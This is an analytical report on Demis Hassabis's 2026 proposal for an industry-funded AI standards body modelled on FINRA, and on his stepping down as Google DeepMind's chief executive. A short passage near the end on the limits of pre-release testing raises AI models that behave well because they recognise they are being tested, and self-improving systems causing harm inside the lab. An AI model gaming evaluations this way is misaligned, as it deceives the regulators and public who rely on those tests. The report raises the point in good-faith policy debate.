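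No published source shows that either plan came from the other. Bloomberg says that the draft "aligns" broadly with Hassabis's suggestions. On 4 August, when the details of the draft were still not public, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote that the draft "appears generally consistent" with his proposal, but neither source claims that he inspired it.

The Treasury is unlikely to have taken the idea from the published essay. Hassabis published it on a Tuesday, and the president's chief of staff had the draft by the end of the week, so officials had probably started work earlier. If Hassabis did influence the draft, he more likely did so in the early summer talks with Bessent that the Wall Street Journal described.

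The idea could also have reached the Treasury through the versions that Thomas and Google had published by June. Bessent's own officials would already have known about FINRA, since financial regulation is part of their daily work. The Treasury could even have influenced Hassabis. He had talked about the IAEA and CERN for years before he adopted an American financial regulator as his model, and a conversation with the Treasury secretary might have shown him what the administration would accept. This is only a possibility, but it fits the known dates as well as the explanation that Hassabis influenced the Treasury.

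### The Washington visit

Bloomberg reported that Hassabis would meet policymakers in Washington in the week beginning 20 July to lobby for his plan. It did not name them, and no major outlet appears to have published an account of the meetings. The policymakers may not have included Bessent and Kratsios, because the Wall Street Journal's sources placed his talks with them early in the summer. The Journal also reported that he spoke to US officials in the weeks before he gave up his post, which could include the Washington meetings.

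Hassabis would have found the administration's AI team in disorder. Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI at about this time, after roughly three months in the job. He gave no reason, but Kahn reports a belief that the centre had lost influence in a struggle over which departments should lead on AI. The head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over temporarily. A weaker CAISI strengthened the case for a new testing body with its own money, but it also left Hassabis with fewer technical experts in government who could help set one up.

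Altman had his own meetings in Washington before the end of the month. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*, an unnamed source said he would see Bessent and Lutnick. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that Altman would also meet members of Congress to brief them on OpenAI's latest model.

Officials were then hurrying to finish designing the voluntary review of frontier models that the June order required by 1 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all commented on a draft. Google was therefore helping to design the government's review in the same weeks that Hassabis was asking for a separate body to review the models.

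## Objections to the proposal and the answers to them

Hassabis gave FINRA as his example, so his critics pointed to its record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low. Kahn quotes him as saying that some big brokerages would rather pay a few million dollars occasionally than "devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations".

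### The "restricted" label

The most specific evidence against FINRA concerns a warning label. Under Rule 4111, FINRA can label a brokerage with an unusually bad record "restricted", and the firm must then put money in a separate account to cover customers' claims. Since June 2023, the label has also been due to appear on BrokerCheck, the public database where investors look up brokers.

*Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) reports that nine months after that change, the consulting firm SLCG checked the BrokerCheck records of nearly 3,400 active brokerages and found none labelled as restricted. Kahn reports the same result for the whole first year and adds that SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, since it often testifies for investors who sue brokers, but FINRA declined to say whether it had labelled any firms.

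The rule's design explains part of this. Once a year FINRA counts events such as settled complaints and pending investigations, and divides them by the firm's number of brokers. A firm with 12 brokers and three settled complaints, for example, scores 0.25, above the limit of 0.20 for its size. FINRA gives a firm that qualifies for the first time 30 days to dismiss staff and have its score recalculated. If the firm dismisses one broker responsible for two of the complaints, it has 11 brokers and one complaint, and its score falls to 0.09. There are six such measures, and a firm must reach the limit on at least two, so a firm that reaches it on only two can avoid the rule by improving one score.

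In 2022, firms dismissed brokers with bad records to stay under the limits. FINRA's defenders could call that a success, because the threat worked before anyone had to carry it out. But a dismissed broker can often find work at another firm.

FINRA had used the label at least once by 2026. In February it designated Reid & Rudiger, a New York brokerage, as restricted and told it to set aside $133,000. The firm asked for a hearing and lost on 29 June (*Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC*, 2026). By then the label hardly mattered, because FINRA had expelled the firm, which had nine brokers, twelve days earlier (InvestmentNews, *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*, 2026). Churning means trading a customer's account mainly to earn commissions. FINRA found that the firm's excessive trading had cost customers about $2.7 million, according to Business Wire.

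FINRA can therefore be severe with a small firm, but critics doubt that it is as severe with big ones. When the SEC approved the restricted-firm rule, Financial Planning's *In FINRA's new crosshairs* predicted that it would catch only small and mid-sized brokerages and spare companies like Merrill Lynch and Raymond James. Raymond James's chief operating officer later chaired FINRA's board. An AI regulator would have few small members on which to show that it was tough, and barring Google or OpenAI from selling a model would be a much harder decision than expelling nine brokers.

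### FINRA's request for an industry majority

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which the securities industry would hold more seats than the public. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The smallest permitted board would have seven governors from industry and five from the public, and the largest ten and nine. The chief executive would hold a separate seat.

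The industry could also hold a majority on several committees, including the nominating committee, which currently draws up the list from which the board appoints its public governors. With a majority on both that committee and the board, the industry could choose the public governors who are supposed to restrain it.

The public majority originated in a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly. Nasdaq traders had gained undue influence over the association. It had to accept 14 conditions, including substantial representation for people from outside the industry.

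FINRA argues that circumstances have changed. The association sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict of interest behind the scandal. Professional staff now decide whom to prosecute, and member firms take no part in judging the cases. FINRA also says more industry governors would bring expertise and represent a wider range of firms. The audit committee would keep its public majority. The SEC was still considering the request in late November.

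The sale of Nasdaq is a good argument, but FINRA still has a conflict of interest because it depends on fees from the firms it regulates. In July Thomas cited FINRA's board when he argued for an independent majority, and Hassabis told Axios that he wanted one too. If the SEC lets FINRA drop its own independent majority, supporters of a FINRA for AI will no longer be able to cite it as a precedent. Congress could prevent the same change at an AI regulator by writing the majority into law, so that the regulator could not ask a friendly agency to remove it.

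### Preventing capture

Thomas accepts that the labs might take over their own regulator, but thinks a good structure can prevent it. Besides the two-sided approval of independent governors described earlier, he would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. The supervising agency could veto candidates, inspect the SRO itself, and punish it for failing to enforce its rules. The agency could also act against a lab directly, so if the SRO went easy on a member, the government might take over the case.

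Thomas also expects the labs to watch each other. Every rule burdens some companies more than others, so a lab that can comply easily will want its rivals to comply too. That is plausible for rules that divide the labs, but less so where they share an interest, such as in a long voluntary stage or a lenient limit on jailbreaks. In a group of five or six, a lab that demands harsh treatment of a competitor can expect the same at its own next launch, so all of them may hold back. FINRA has about 3,000 members, which makes such an unspoken truce much harder to maintain.

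Thomas disagrees with Hassabis about who should sit on the board. Hassabis wants winners of the Turing Award, whereas Thomas wants people with judgement and political skill, more like activist investors who buy into a company to challenge its managers. Thomas has the better argument. Under his plan technical staff would write the rules and enforcement staff would run the tests, so the board's main job would be to resist pressure from powerful companies, which a brilliant computer scientist may have no experience of doing.

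Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom are at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doubt that any choice of board members will be enough. They compare an industry-funded AI tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies to grade their bonds, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. The comparison is not exact, because a company could switch to another agency, while a lab could not switch to another Standards Body. But Hassabis also wants a range of outside auditors to help with the tests. If labs could choose their own auditor, they could look for a lenient one.

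Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift", in which the outside members of a board acquire new conflicts of interest and gradually stop putting the public first. Their solution is to split the work into three parts with separate finances:

- Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe and properly tested model.
- The labs would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that builds AI benchmarks.
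- Institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. One possible pairing is RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

Neutral funding for writing the standards would remove the most direct conflict of interest, because no lab would pay for the work of defining a pass. The difficulty is finding that funding. Congress is the obvious source, and writing standards costs far less than running large tests. But a body that needs money from Congress every year is open to political pressure, which is one reason Thomas prefers a levy on computing power. Private foundations would avoid that pressure, but they would be neutral only if their wealth did not come from AI shares.

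Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, thinks a FINRA for AI would be better than nothing but no substitute for full government action. Thomas's plan partly meets this objection because it includes a supervisor with real powers. Hassabis says his Standards Body would be "federally overseen" but does not say what that oversight would involve.

### From voluntary to compulsory testing

Yoshua Bengio, who led the international report on AI safety, criticised the proposal's voluntary start. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the practical case for it but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis wrote only that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the tests worked. The outside auditors in his proposal would help test models rather than check companies.

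The case for Bengio's demand is that, under a voluntary scheme, a lab has the most reason to skip a review when its model is worrying and a competitor is about to launch. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testers currently get access to one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement, and only if the company agrees.

Hassabis's defenders can reply that nobody yet knows how to write a test good enough to require by law. A bad compulsory test could keep useful models off the market and let dangerous ones through with official approval. A trial period would show which tests work. Companies that joined early would help shape the rules, and Thomas expects this to attract them.

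Congress could satisfy both sides by fixing the timetable at the start. It could, for example, make the tests compulsory after 18 months unless the supervising agency explained publicly why they were not ready. The labs would then have a reason to improve the tests during the trial, since they would soon have to pass them. For the meantime, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a contract in which each lab commits both money and model access for several years, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. That would stop a lab from leaving after a bad result, but a lab could still refuse to sign.

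### Powers that need an act of Congress

Hassabis could set up a voluntary body without new legislation, but the compulsory stage would need a statute, as Thomas says of his own SRO. The Commerce Department used its existing export powers to stop Fable 5, but a private organisation has no such powers.

Even Congress could not give the job to a private body without government oversight. The private nondelegation doctrine requires the government to approve an SRO's rules, and Thomas reports that some courts have indicated that the government supervisor must also be able to edit them. He also thinks that giving an SRO the sole right to enforce its rules would raise the same constitutional problem, so the supervisor would also need enforcement powers.

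Thomas wants a private board because the president can dismiss the heads of federal agencies. But the more power the board has, the more control over it the Constitution requires the government to keep, which weakens the main attraction of his plan. He would limit that control by law. The supervising agency could edit rules only on listed subjects, would have to give reasons, and could be taken to court. A president could still have the agency reject any rule he disliked, so the board would be better protected from being forced to act than from being blocked.

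Government approval could also slow the body down. Hassabis wants to revise the tests about every three months and eventually keep some of them secret. FINRA's rule changes usually go out for public comment, which isn't possible for a secret test. The formal rules could instead specify which dangers the tests must measure and what counts as a pass, while staff wrote the questions. For this to work, courts would have to accept that choosing the questions did not amount to making new rules.

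Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency all the advantages of an SRO, including high salaries, industry funding and quick procedures. But he argues that in practice Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, while it has repeatedly created private regulators that can pay market salaries.

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. When competitors agree to delay their products, customers have less to choose from and may pay more, whatever the reason for the delay. Thomas wants Congress to exempt "safety coordination". Until then, he says, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

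Neither route clearly covers a slowdown. Agreeing to stop training larger models is a far more drastic kind of coordination than sharing safety test results. An exemption broad enough to allow it would be easy to abuse, because the leading labs could halt progress across the field while they were ahead. Requiring each slowdown to have the supervisor's approval and an end date would reduce that risk. Aaron Scher, one of the plan's critics, doubts that the Standards Body could start, verify or enforce a slowdown at all. An antitrust exemption would not resolve his doubts, because it would make an agreement legal without forcing labs to keep it.

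### Benchmarks or training compute

A regulator also has to decide which models to examine. Hassabis would use benchmark scores, while Thomas would begin with the amount of computation used in training. He would require any developer with a model at or above 10²⁶ operations to join. Computation is easy to define, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market in July were above his threshold.

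Thomas's threshold fails to pick out the most capable models, and Anthropic's experience shows how quickly such a threshold can become outdated. The company disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in December 2026, that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

The threshold works better for the purpose Thomas gave it, which is to identify companies. A single model above it would make Anthropic a member, and Thomas does not limit the safety tests to models above the threshold. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was big enough, though it does not prove it. The main gap is that a lab building only efficient models could match the best systems in the world without ever having to join. Thomas would let the supervisor designate individual companies,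 but he intends this for firms that have plainly organized themselves to evade the rules, which an efficient lab would not have done.

The gap would widen as training methods improved. If each year's advances halved the computation needed for a given level of ability, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028. It would then fall below the threshold but have the same dangerous abilities. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, the figure in Amodei's plan, would delay this by a few years but cover more models. Amodei's financial conditions would also exempt a small, efficient lab.

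Benchmarks avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do, but they too go out of date, as models reach full marks. Thomas warns that with either measure, existing members would want to set the threshold to suit themselves, since it determines who pays for compliance and who votes. He would therefore have the government supervisor set it. Hassabis gives that decision to the Standards Body, which makes his version more vulnerable to capture on this point.

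Computing thresholds and ability tests work better together. A developer could be required to run a short set of screening tests on any model above a low computing threshold, and whether the model needed a full review could then depend on its scores. Thomas and Google expect ability tests to replace computation as the measure eventually, and Anthropic's figures are a reason to make the change soon.

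Nguyen and colleagues have a deeper objection to benchmarks because a score describes one version of a model on one day. They want the regulator to certify a lab's procedures and continuous monitoring instead, which suits products that change every few weeks. But a lab can follow good procedures and still produce a dangerous model, so procedures alone would be a poor basis for Hassabis's compulsory pass. Nguyen and colleagues also want the regulator to state plainly that its early results are provisional. That would be honest, but it might make a ban on a particular product harder to defend in court.

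### Models that would escape review

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, asked whether a company could avoid the whole scheme by never releasing its model. On a plain reading, it could, because Hassabis ties both stages to a model's release. Scher thinks much of the danger lies in companies' internal use of unreleased models.

Thomas closes the gap in principle by requiring internal models to pass safety tests too. His examiners would also audit how a lab chose its data and trained its models. Timing the tests would be difficult because internal models have no launch date. Researchers may start using a new model for small jobs while it is still in training and rely on it more each week. A rule could set the deadline at the point where a model begins to write code or run experiments without close supervision. The labs would complain that a 30-day wait at that stage held up their research.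 Customers would not see the wait, as they would a delayed launch, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

Military models would be even harder to regulate. No regulator modeled on FINRA can deal with the foreign ones that Kahn worries about, because its only leverage over developers abroad is the threat of losing the US market. Hassabis hopes his scheme will lead to shared international standards, but a government that keeps a military model secret is unlikely to submit it for testing. A rule on access to the US market might also not cover an American model built solely for the Pentagon.

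For open-weight models, Thomas proposes the government register described earlier. The public would pay for the first test, and anyone who wanted a failed model retested after repairs would pay for the retest. This partly answers David Sacks's fear that regulation would shut open models down, because the models could be approved without their makers having to pay. A dishonest business could still lie about whether it had weakened a model's safeguards.

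Thomas's focus on businesses is reasonable for ordinary harms such as leaked data or unreliable advice. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because one person with a downloaded model could do enormous damage while adding almost nothing to total use. The register would not cover that person. Testing the model before publication might reduce the risk, but only if the developer agreed to it or feared losing American business.

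Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set the world's standards. They would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and set aside money to study effects on matters such as privacy. Foreign board members could not see everything, so the body would publish its ratings, give detailed findings to the lab concerned, and restrict the most dangerous details to people with security clearance. Allies would still have to trust the ratings, though they might never see the most important evidence behind them. China would have no seat and even less reason to accept the results.

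### Whether testing is enough

Some critics thought Hassabis had exaggerated what was coming. Noah Smith, an economics writer, calculated what Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution would mean. American living standards rose fivefold between 1870 and 1970, so ten times that increase in a tenth of the time would be a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or growth of about 48% a year. Even if such growth is implausible, the case for testing still holds, because models could already find and exploit software flaws in 2026.

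Other critics took Hassabis's warnings seriously but thought his proposal did far too little. Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI company Conjecture, wanted governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and objected that the plan would "give industry regulatory power". Scher called for a halt backed by a long-term international treaty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the plan included a way to find out whether models were dangerous but no steps for dealing with those that were.

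These critics start from Hassabis's own statements. He thinks AGI is a few years away, that nobody knows what will happen, and that people may struggle to control systems that improve themselves. Testing before release works well for cars because a model that fails its crash test never reaches the road, but a self-improving AI system might do harm while still in the laboratory. It might also behave well during a test because it recognised that it was being tested. And if experts put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 5% to 90%, as Scher says, even 5% is alarming, since no regulator would approve an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

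The usual reply is that stronger measures are politically unlikely. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be "the closest thing we are going to get" from an administration that has repeatedly rejected licensing. A prohibition would be even less likely to pass. If the United States stopped alone, developers elsewhere could continue, and negotiating a treaty might take longer than the time Hassabis thinks is left before AGI. But anyone who expects to need a treaty within a few years should want talks to begin at once.

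A better reply is that a prohibition would need much of what the Standards Body would build. Governments cannot ban a level of ability without a way to measure it, or enforce the ban without skilled inspectors who have access to the labs. Leahy and Scher could accept this and still worry that the labs would have too much influence over the inspectors, or that a run of passing grades would persuade politicians that they had dealt with the problem. Much would depend on whether the body published failing results. If a respected tester announced that it could not show a leading model to be safe, that would strengthen the case for stopping far more than any open letter could, but Hassabis does not say whether the public would see such a result.

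## 5 August 2026: Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

On Wednesday 5 August, at the end of the working day in London, Pichai and Hassabis told Google DeepMind's staff that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive. He had published his essay 22 days earlier. Within minutes of the announcement, news broke that Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, was leaving Google. Alphabet's shares fell 4 or 5%. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that the London staff were shocked and could not tell whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted.

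### The new posts

Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and kept his job running Isomorphic Labs. Pichai and Hassabis published notes to staff that day. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities". He would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", advise the lab's leaders from London, and do more at Isomorphic.

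Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took charge of it as senior vice president. He had worked there for 13 years and started its deep learning team. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's developer tools. He reports to Pichai, and nobody now holds the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), some employees saw the lesser title as another loss of influence for a once-independent lab. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its research autonomy.

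Kavukcuoglu had already been doing much of the job. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, a new post in which he reported directly to Pichai. He remained chief technology officer of DeepMind, where he reported to Hassabis, so he had two bosses for almost fourteen months, until the August reshuffle left him with one. Five sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, that he had taken over model development more than a year earlier. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, concludes that the news "doesn't mean much", because Hassabis had not been running the lab day to day.

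Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, which commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) cites a New York Times interview in which Dean said that working outside a public company left his team freer to make choices that were not purely in its financial interest. Google told Axios that Dean's and Hassabis's moves were unconnected, although it had announced them together.

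### Who decides on releases and safety

Pichai and Hassabis did not say who makes the final decision to release a model. The reporting line suggests that Kavukcuoglu decides and Pichai can overrule him. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis. Pichai described Hassabis's remaining role as "advising across models and research", and neither man mentioned a right to hold a model back.

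If the Standards Body existed, Kavukcuoglu or Pichai would now be responsible for handing over each new Gemini model and deciding what to do if the testers found a problem.

Neither note to staff assigns responsibility for safety to anyone. Later in August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility would leave DeepMind in early September and join Google's global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about the team's access.

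Google made a good argument against such a move in 2024, when it transferred responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says this was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". A team outside the lab might feel freer to criticise the people who want to launch a model. But global affairs has to defend the company in public, which could put a different kind of pressure on the team. Nothing reported about the 2026 move indicates that global affairs can approve or stop a release.

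At a staff meeting about the reshuffle, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure, according to two of the sources in the report carried by Euronext. The leaders also told staff that their daily work would stay the same. Hassabis talked about how AI could advance science and change society, the long-term questions he would deal with as chair.

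### The reasons Google and Hassabis gave

Hassabis presented the move as his own decision. He told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to concentrate on "the big picture" and to influence what happened next. He called improving human health the most important use of AI and wanted to speed up work at Isomorphic.

Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally", and that they had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could give his "full attention" to shaping the future of AGI. "Full attention" was an exaggeration, since Hassabis was also going to do more at a drug company. Pichai also wanted to speed up Google's work on AI. He described the lab as "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", but did not name the areas.

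A Google spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis was taking an expanded role to focus on advancing science and long-term strategy. Google gave a similar answer a week after the announcement, when the Wall Street Journal asked about his talks on a safety body. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language account of that answer, the spokesperson said Hassabis had chosen the new role and would focus more on scientific breakthroughs and the future direction of AGI.

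These statements are consistent, but they all come from Hassabis or his employer, and companies usually describe a famous executive's departure as a choice, whether or not it was one. The statements are also vague about what shaping AGI involves, which could be lobbying for a regulator, choosing lines of research, or giving speeches. Neither note to staff mentions the Standards Body or any other form of regulation, although Hassabis had published his plan three weeks earlier.

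### The reasons reporters offered

The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro was the most visible of Google's troubles. Google unveiled the model in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and was still testing the model in August. According to Nolan, the company missed three deadlines in all. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's best released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

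Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding. One said that since the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI's chatbot, while its rivals moved ahead with AI that writes software. Another thought the "internal debacle" might have hastened the shift of power, because Google tends to reorganise when something goes badly, but this engineer was guessing at the motives of people much higher up. Google did not attribute the change to the delays.

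The late model doesn't easily explain why Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job, because Pichai promoted Kavukcuoglu, who had overseen model development for more than a year and was at least as responsible for the delay. The delay is a more plausible reason if Pichai blamed it on the divided leadership or a shortage of computing power. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* recounts that Pichai told Wall Street analysts in July that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to relieve constraints on its TPUs, the chips it designs for AI. The lab needed those chips to train models, but Google's products and business customers needed them too.

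Reporters also pointed to the loss of senior researchers. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. Staff gave Nolan several explanations, including large offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich when OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares to the public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

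Some people left over politics. In April Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June, citing the deal. London staff began trying to form a union in May.

The departures are documented, but there is little evidence that they led Pichai to replace Hassabis. Replacing him could easily have prompted more staff to leave, since many had joined a lab that he founded. Two of Nolan's sources did criticise his leadership. One said that Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had come out of retirement to work on AI, was very hands-on, but that Hassabis never seemed to walk around the Gemini area. A former employee called him "known but not seen". Google replied that he was often in the London office and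 regularly visited the Californian headquarters.

The best-supported business explanation is that Google wanted one person to run model development. The June 2025 appointment and the new reporting line support this, as do the accounts of five people who told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu was already in charge. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Kavukcuoglu was also the only one of Gemini's joint leaders still at the company. A Google executive told Semafor that the change should help the company develop AI faster.

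Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to California in 2025. A dozen people told the Financial Times that the reshuffle concentrated power over AI in California and strengthened Brin's influence, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*. Google disputes that power was moving to California and points out that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership are still in London. That does not settle the matter, because Kavukcuoglu, who controls Gemini, works in California and reports to someone who also works there.

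In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cited two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive when he would rather be a scientist. Albergotti, who interviewed Hassabis in June, thought he seemed uninterested in Google's AI products. The sources may well be friends or colleagues who want the move to look dignified. However, the 2025 appointment supports their timing, since Hassabis had begun to share control of the lab's most important work long before he stepped down as chief executive.

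Constantin also mentions a suspicion, reported by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, that a falling-out caused the change, but treats it as informed speculation. A falling-out would contradict the friendly version, although people can disagree with their boss and still be glad to leave a job.

### Whether the watchdog plan played a part

The Wall Street Journal's report invited readers to connect Hassabis's two summer stories, because it placed his talks about a safety body in his last weeks as chief executive. The month looked like this:

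| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Hassabis publishes his essay and tells Axios that he wants the body working before the end of the year |
| Mid-July | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses another release date |
| Week of 20 July | Hassabis plans to lobby for the proposal in Washington |
| 22 July | Alphabet reports revenue up 24%, but spends more cash than it brings in for the first time since it sold shares to the public in 2004 |
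| 5 August | Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job |
| 12 August | The Wall Street Journal reports his talks about the safety body |
| 13 August | 凤凰网科技 publishes its summary of that report, including Google's reply |

Hassabis worked on the plan before he left the post. He signed the essay as chief executive and told Axios on the record that he had been talking to the administration. The Journal's unnamed sources said he had been spending more and more of his time on the project, which fits Pichai's remark about his work outside the company.

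There is only indirect evidence that Hassabis left to work on the Standards Body. He wanted more time to influence what happened with AGI, and a regulator would be one way to do so. Albergotti lists preventing an accidental catastrophe among Hassabis's passions, along with curing diseases and discovering materials. But nobody has quoted Hassabis saying he gave up the job for the Standards Body, and he also had other plans for his time, above all at Isomorphic.

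The dates make it less likely that the plan was Hassabis's main reason for stepping down. Kavukcuoglu's promotion came thirteen months before the essay, when Hassabis was publicly asking for adaptable regulation and international cooperation but had not proposed an American standards body. Pichai said the two men had discussed the new role for a long time. The promotion may instead have led to the plan, because once Kavukcuoglu was looking after Gemini, Hassabis had more time to write a proposal and take it to officials and rival labs. He may then have found that he preferred this work and given up the chief executive's title.

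No published source supports the claim that Hassabis lost the job because of his plan. Google had published its own plan for an industry-funded regulator in June, with many of the same features, although a company racing to catch up might not want its laboratory's chief to propose compulsory tests and a possible slowdown. When the Journal asked about the safety body, Google praised Hassabis's suitability for work on AI safety. It had also just given him a post at its parent company. Pichai freed him from his daily duties and announced that he would shape the future of AGI, which suggests that Pichai was not trying to silence him.

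Google treated Hassabis's essay favourably, but the two could still have quarrelled in private. His plan went further than the company's by including a test that had to be passed before sale and a coordinated slowdown, either of which could have worried Google. No account has appeared of Pichai or the board objecting to either measure.

More plausibly, the watchdog project may have made it a little clearer that Hassabis was no longer doing a chief executive's job. Lobbying took up some of his time, employees complained that he was absent, and Pichai gave his outside activities as a reason for changing his role. But the project was a small part of a long withdrawal, and his work at Isomorphic could have had the same effect.

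### His standing as an advocate

As chief executive, Hassabis could have offered to make Google DeepMind the first lab to submit a model to the new body. Now he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. He already reported to Pichai, and Kavukcuoglu already ran Gemini, which limits the practical loss. But officials and competitors had reason to take an offer more seriously from the head of the lab than from its chair.

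The loss would matter most for the coordinated slowdown. If Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed that each lab would delay its next large training run by three months, Amodei and Altman could order the delay because they run their companies, but Hassabis could only recommend it to the people who control Google's models and chips. His rivals would therefore take a bigger risk in trusting the agreement, since the danger he had described at Stanford was that one lab would carry on while the others held back.

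In return, Hassabis has more time, and his employer has made AGI strategy part of his job. Pichai called the work "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity". Hassabis now has permission to spend his days with governments and other labs, but he does so on Alphabet's behalf. The spokesperson's phrase about scientific breakthroughs suggests that the company also expects a good deal of science from him.

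He is also no longer the person investors and journalists hold responsible for whether Gemini beats its competitors. This could make it easier to answer a suspicion that Anthropic or OpenAI might have had about the plan, that a rival was asking them to wait. Albergotti estimated that Google's models were about six months behind the best at coding, and a slowdown generally hurts the leaders more than the companies trying to catch up. The suspicion would not disappear, because Hassabis still has a strong interest in Alphabet's success.

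He remains an insider, with posts at both the lab and its parent company. If the Standards Body copied FINRA's rule against material business ties, he could not take one of the independent seats that he wanted to make up most of its board. He could represent the industry on the board, where his knowledge of unreleased models would be useful, but he would be a poor choice to lead a body that had to decide whether Gemini passed.

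Hassabis could have left Google, as Dean did. Dean went to an outside company, with Alphabet's money and computers, partly for the freedom to put other things before profit. Hassabis could have campaigned for the Standards Body as a Nobel laureate with no lab to defend. He would have been more independent, but he would have lost his daily contact with the people building Google's models and whatever influence he still has over them. One engineer told Nolan that colleagues at DeepMind were asking whether the chairmanship was a step towards phasing him out of the company anyway.

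## August to December 2026: what became of the proposal

When Hassabis changed jobs on 5 August, the Trump administration was still working on its own plan for a FINRA-like AI regulator. That plan stalled later that month. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then turned to setting up a standards body themselves, with no federal supervisor, and hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No report that it had opened seems to have appeared by 6 December, so Hassabis was likely to miss his target of a working body by the end of the year.

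### The government's secret review framework

Federal officials finished designing the voluntary review of new models around 1 August, the deadline set by the June order. The White House did not publish the design. According to *A secret AI framework won't work*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, the White House showed the text only to the leaders of frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

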